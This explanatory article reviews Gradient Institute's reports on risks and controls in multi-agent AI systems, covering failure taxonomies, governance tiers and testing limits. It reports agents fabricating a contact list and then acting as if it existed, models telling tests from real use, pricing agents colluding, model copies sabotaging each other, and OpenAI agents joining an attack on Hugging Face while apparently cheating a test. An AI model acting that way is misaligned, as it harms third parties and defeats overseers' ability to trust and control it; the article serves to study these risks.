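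Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. They don't explain how to choose the factor, and if no failures occur in the simulation, the result is zero whatever the factor. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 runs. Reid and colleagues recognise that simulation under normal conditions is bad at finding rare failures and recommend red teaming for them.

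Staged testing also assumes that agents behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evidence from the early stages in particular. Gradient Institute was one of that report's civil society reviewers, which reflects some standing in the field but is not an endorsement of the 2025 study.

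### How strong the evidence is

Reid and colleagues reviewed other people's studies and invented the six business examples, but ran no experiments. They acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies protect their reputations, and they expected a serious public failure before long.

One of the report's main sources is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of work by agent teams built with seven popular software frameworks. They derived 14 failure modes by closely reading 150 records. Human experts who applied the list agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The study is good evidence that agent teams of that period often failed and of how they failed, but weaker evidence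 that teamwork was to blame, since one of its three categories of failure is faulty system design, and a lone agent can also suffer from bad instructions.

After the Gradient Institute report, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested one single-agent design and four team designs on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran 260 combinations and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, a team whose agents worked without communicating lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%.

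The difference depended largely on whether the work could be divided. Separate agents can study a company's regulatory filings, news coverage and operations at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget discussing those steps. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

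Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members never communicated and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, while the proportion of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The design with the 17.2-fold figure joined the agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so its figure describes a system with no error checking.

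Checking reduced some kinds of error. Single agents omitted necessary information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. But the most elaborate design, which combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents, produced coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, and a lone agent cannot make such errors. Reid and colleagues mention the benefits of voting and averaging only briefly, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest those benefits deserved more space.

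Mixing models to avoid a monoculture lowered some teams' scores in a small trial on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals gained 2 points. A company that wants independent reviewers may therefore have to accept some weaker ones.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each. The fixed budget of about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt also put teams at a disadvantage, because a company that adds agents would normally pay for more computing. Applying the 45% threshold to current systems would require new tests.

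Kim and colleagues measured whether agents completed a task, whereas Caetano's summary is about safety. A team of agents can fail at a task, such as building a wall in Minecraft, without harming anyone. Caetano told Everingham that failures could be catastrophic in banking, energy or healthcare. That is plausible given what systems in those sectors control, but neither the 2025 report nor the experiments above estimate how likely such catastrophes are.

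### A taxonomy based on goals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025, five months before the Gradient Institute report. They wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Unlike the Gradient Institute report, it classifies failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't, as competing sellers might. The paper also lists seven risk factors that make failures more likely or more severe, including private information, competitive pressure and feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other.

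Most of the Gradient Institute examples fall under miscoordination. The dispute over $9,999 orders is a conflict, and Reid and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues on mixed motives. Monoculture collapse is harder to classify, because the five fraud-detection agents share a goal and don't get in each other's way, but all miss the same fraud. A company auditing its own agents would find the Gradient Institute list more useful here, because it draws attention to which model each agent uses.

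Hammond and colleagues' categories are more useful when the agents belong to different owners, who may have reasons to deceive each other or to collude against their customers. Evidence for this case was also limited, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Reid and colleagues left agents with different owners to future work, and DISR later funded a second report on them.

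## The 2026 report on agents that cross organisational boundaries

On 10 August 2026, the Australian AI Safety Institute released Gradient Institute's second report on agents, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, as the Safety Institute's first publication. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that the available controls, and who can apply them, depend on how much governance the interacting agents share. Caetano is again the last author, this time of five.

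The report draws on published studies and consultations with ten people in industry, not on new experiments. The consultations suggest that much of the report is about the near future. In mid-2026, companies seldom connected their agents to each other on purpose, and most of the agents they exposed to customers did narrow jobs such as extracting details from claims documents. In one of the report's best examples of bargaining between companies, a system negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers still use human negotiators.

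### One purchasing agent in three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do. In an *open environment*, no central authority governs the agents.

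Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys servers. While it deals only with the company's own warehouse and finance agents, the company can read every message, halt any agent and restore the company's records to an earlier state. If the agent requests 100 servers from the warehouse instead of 10, the company can cancel the request.

In the report's example, a company's agent negotiates with suppliers' agents on an online marketplace. The company authorises it to spend $20,000, realises partway through that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company can read its own agent's records but not the seller's. The company cannot cancel the purchase alone, because the seller may already have shipped the goods, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

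The company could have prevented this by making the agent check its limit again before committing. An agent that deals only with colleagues needs the same safeguard, but the consequences of omitting it are worse on a marketplace. Only the marketplace can add a cooling-off period during which buyers may withdraw.

Now suppose the agent shops on the open web and uses a price-comparison tool from a public directory. The tool might skew its results or copy the data it receives. The company can see what its agent sent and received, and it can stop the agent or cap its spending. But it has nobody to complain to, and it cannot remove the tool from the directory or retrieve any data the tool copied.

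| Tier | What the owner can inspect | What it can stop | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Every agent, message and record | Any agent | The whole system |
| Federated | Its own agent, and whatever the rules oblige others to share | Its own agent; the marketplace may suspend others | Its own systems; a bad deal only through the marketplace or the seller |
| Open | Its own agent and the messages it exchanges | Its own agent | Its own systems |

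Reid and colleagues argue that the open-web danger is growing. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and infer that agents, not people, increasingly supply the tools in the directories. But someone who writes a tool with an AI coding assistant may still check it and take responsibility for it, so the figure is weak evidence about how many tools have no responsible owner.

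### Four kinds of failure

*Miscoordination* occurs when cooperating agents misread each other. For example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a Sydney conference, and the chatbot passes the request on in plain text. The booking agent fills the gaps by assuming the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with required fields, so the booking agent stops and asks when the departure airport is blank.

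*Propagation* means that an error, a false belief, private data or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. The report's main case comes from AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, in which agents built on different companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event. One, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held the list. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days trying to find or rebuild it, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

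Sage could have recorded which agent created each file and on what evidence, which would have exposed the empty file. Forms would have helped less, because an agent can enter a false value in the right field. The Village already used a mix of models, and this did not prevent the failure. Diversity among models is also harder to obtain than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

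Miscoordination and propagation can occur in any tier, and they cover most of the six failure modes in the 2025 report. *Strategic and incentive failures* arise when each agent pursues its owner's goal and the combined result is harmful. The report's example is a marketplace where several sellers each tell a pricing agent to maximise profit. No seller mentions collusion, and the marketplace forbids it, yet prices settle well above the competitive level.

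This can happen without the agents exchanging any messages. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price (the figures are invented). If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day, but its rival matches the cut the next day and both then earn $4 a day. Over five days, the seller that cut its price earns 18 + 4 × 4 = $34, compared with $50 if it had left the price alone. An agent that learns from results will stop undercutting. Faster software strengthens the effect, because an agent gains almost nothing from a price cut that its rival matches within minutes.

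The best real-world evidence predates LLM agents, for which the evidence comes from simulations. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

Collusion also differs from the other cases because the agents' owners profit from it and so have little reason to look for it. The marketplace must therefore require owners to monitor their agents, and must watch prices itself. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace could automatically suspend sellers whose prices rise together. That could punish honest sellers, because prices also rise together when everyone's costs go up. The marketplace would need cost data to tell the difference.

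*Infrastructure and environment failures* come from what agents do to a system they share, such as a market, a water supply or a reputation service. In a Sybil attack, one agent poses as many. For example, it can register several identities with a reputation service and use each one to report good dealings with the others. Another company's agent then looks up one of those identities, finds a long record of satisfied partners, and trusts it.

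The operator of an identity service can counter this by tying every identity to a verified person or organisation, so that a reputation service can discount endorsements from a single owner. A company that relies on the score cannot do this itself and can only limit how much it risks on an unfamiliar agent. The check fails if the attacker takes control of other people's agents, because those agents do have different owners.

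Reid and colleagues see some evidence of fabricated identities on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. This ratio shows that identities are easy to create, but it doesn't measure how many of them deceived anyone, since a person may openly run dozens of agents.

### Restricting an agent or relying on shared standards

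A company can refuse to deploy agents in open environments. If it does deploy them, Reid and colleagues offer it two opposite designs.

One option is to restrict the agent to a few tools, a narrow goal and fixed procedures, and to treat every other agent as a possible attacker. The company can do all of this alone. Its purchasing agent might compare prices from approved suppliers and leave the order to a member of staff. But these restrictions remove much of what makes an agent useful. For example, the agent cannot look for a new supplier when every approved one runs out of stock.

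The other is to rely on *polycentric governance*, in which independent parties voluntarily adopt common standards and infrastructure. A broadly capable purchasing agent would look up a seller in an identity registry, verify its credentials, check its reputation and then negotiate. It could trade with sellers its owner had never heard of. But its owner would depend on services run by others, which attackers can corrupt and most of which have not been built.

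Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. The comparison is useful, but such a certificate shows only that a site's operator controls its address, so a scam site can have one too. An agent credential would identify an owner to pursue after a fraud, but it likewise wouldn't show that the agent was honest.

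Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Without a central provider, issuers have no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for months.

Payment companies have built some of the pieces. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and merchants and banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. The report lists this under open environments, but it looks more like federated governance because the operator sets conditions for everyone who uses the system. Of the two designs, restricting the agent is the only one most companies can fully adopt today.

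### Where the framework is weak

Contrary to the report's conclusion, strategic failures do have an equivalent within one organisation. In an example from the 2025 report, the stock agent split its purchases into orders of $9,999 to get round the cash agent. An experiment quoted on the link blog skybrian-links also suggests that such failures can occur within one organisation. Researchers told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling each other's accounts.

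Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, even a team, so some of these disputes would fall into the federated tier. But the three copies had one operator, who could have stopped them all. The tiers measure only control, and conflicting goals are a separate problem from limited control.

The authors also write that a company enters a tier through its own deployment decisions. Elsewhere they warn that a company may build a service for human customers and then find customers' agents using it. The company is then dealing with agents whose owners it doesn't know, without having decided to. It may not know this is happening, because nobody can force an agent to identify itself as one.

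The report covers a selection of risks, chosen partly for the strength of the evidence. It gives no overall estimate of how often each failure happens or how much each control reduces it. A company can therefore use the report to check whether it has overlooked something, but not to work out which control to pay for first. The report does, however, describe forms with fixed fields as especially worthwhile.

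The report excludes failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. This is a large omission for collusion and false identities, since people have strong reasons to arrange both. The report describes a well-prepared marketplace in which sellers find signs of collusion in their own agents' reasoning, tell the marketplace and withdraw the agents, even though this reduces their profits. It also excludes dealings between consumers' personal agents, mixed teams of people and agents, and the gradual loss of human influence as agents take over more decisions.

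The report makes no policy recommendations, although it comes close. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise agent identities, and they warn that shared safeguards will cost more to add later. They describe other gaps, such as having no one who could halt a failure spreading across several platforms, but leave the response to regulators and legal scholars.

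In its summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the framework a world first. It says that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but later says that "entirely new types of failure emerge" when agents interact. The first claim fits the cases better, because cartels and fake reviews are old and agents mainly make them faster and cheaper.

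Testing may be the hardest of the open problems acknowledged in the report. Ten agents that can each take one of five actions have 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations in a single round. The same starting point can also lead to different results, so testers must repeat each run. Under federated governance, a company cannot test the whole system unless its rivals bring their agents to a joint exercise. In an open environment, the test soon goes out of date. For example, a booking agent that passed against a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later.

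Some controls also conflict with each other or make the agents less useful. Human supervisors need messages they can read, but agents may coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot follow. Agents need to share information to reach a deal, but this can reveal secrets. For example, a purchasing agent that explains why it needs servers by Friday may disclose a product launch.

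### When the operator did not plan the interaction

In 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them began to cooperate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Gradient Institute's explainer *When single AI agents become a swarm* calls this the largest of several recent cases in which agents at leading AI developers began working together without being explicitly told to.

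Reid and colleagues do not discuss the incident. Gradient Institute's *Your July 2026 Gradient Brief* (2026) mentioned it ten days before Reid and colleagues' report came out, but Axios did not publish the investigators' findings until 29 August.

Their definition of a multi-agent system nevertheless covers it, because the agents formed such a system as soon as one could affect what another did or knew, whatever OpenAI intended. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources similarly warns that agents may interact "incidentally when given independent tasks in the same operating environment".

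The tiers are less helpful. OpenAI ran all the agents, so their cooperation falls under singular governance, where the owner supposedly has "unilateral reach over the whole". But the authority to stop an agent is little use if the operator has not noticed what the agent is doing. Many of the controls for that tier depend on the owner knowing which agents are connected. For instance, a company can require forms only in channels it has set up.

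Reid and colleagues place more relevant controls under federated governance, including confining agents to monitored channels and watching for patterns across the whole population. Their discussion of groups that acquire abilities or goals no member had alone appears only under open environments. They advise reading the tiers in order, but they also tell companies to identify their tier and choose controls for it. A company that runs all its own agents could follow the second piece of advice and miss the material it most needs.

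They also think it is feasible, under singular governance and with good records, to trace a failure to the agents that caused it. At OpenAI, outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing events, Axios reported. Even an inquiry that quick is far too slow to interrupt an attack.

The agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat on the test, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, and it is unclear how strongly they influenced one another. The incident is therefore not a clear example of safe agents becoming unsafe as a group. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If this account is right, better behaviour by individual agents might have prevented much of the harm, and a company needs to test both the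 agents and the group.

Cooperation among one owner's agents can also be deliberate and useful. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. Anthropic had chosen how the agents would communicate and added a check on their findings.

### Caetano's next question

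Gradient Institute announced the August report in *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, which presents multi-agent risk as a matter of keeping control over AI systems as well as running them efficiently. This is the institute's position, and the announcement does not quote Caetano. The institute has since announced a public conversation between Caetano and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, about what evidence would justify trusting a claim that an AI system built by other AI systems is safe, and whether anyone can supply that evidence. The event announcement does not include either man's answer.

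The report that Caetano co-wrote gives one reason for doubt, which is that a test can prove an agent is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, because the agent may behave differently when the incentives change. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies not to rely on what an unknown agent appears unable to do, and to test their own defences against a capable attacker. A company can follow that advice by keeping outside agents away from anything valuable, but a developer whose agents are building its next model has already given them access to the most valuable thing it owns.
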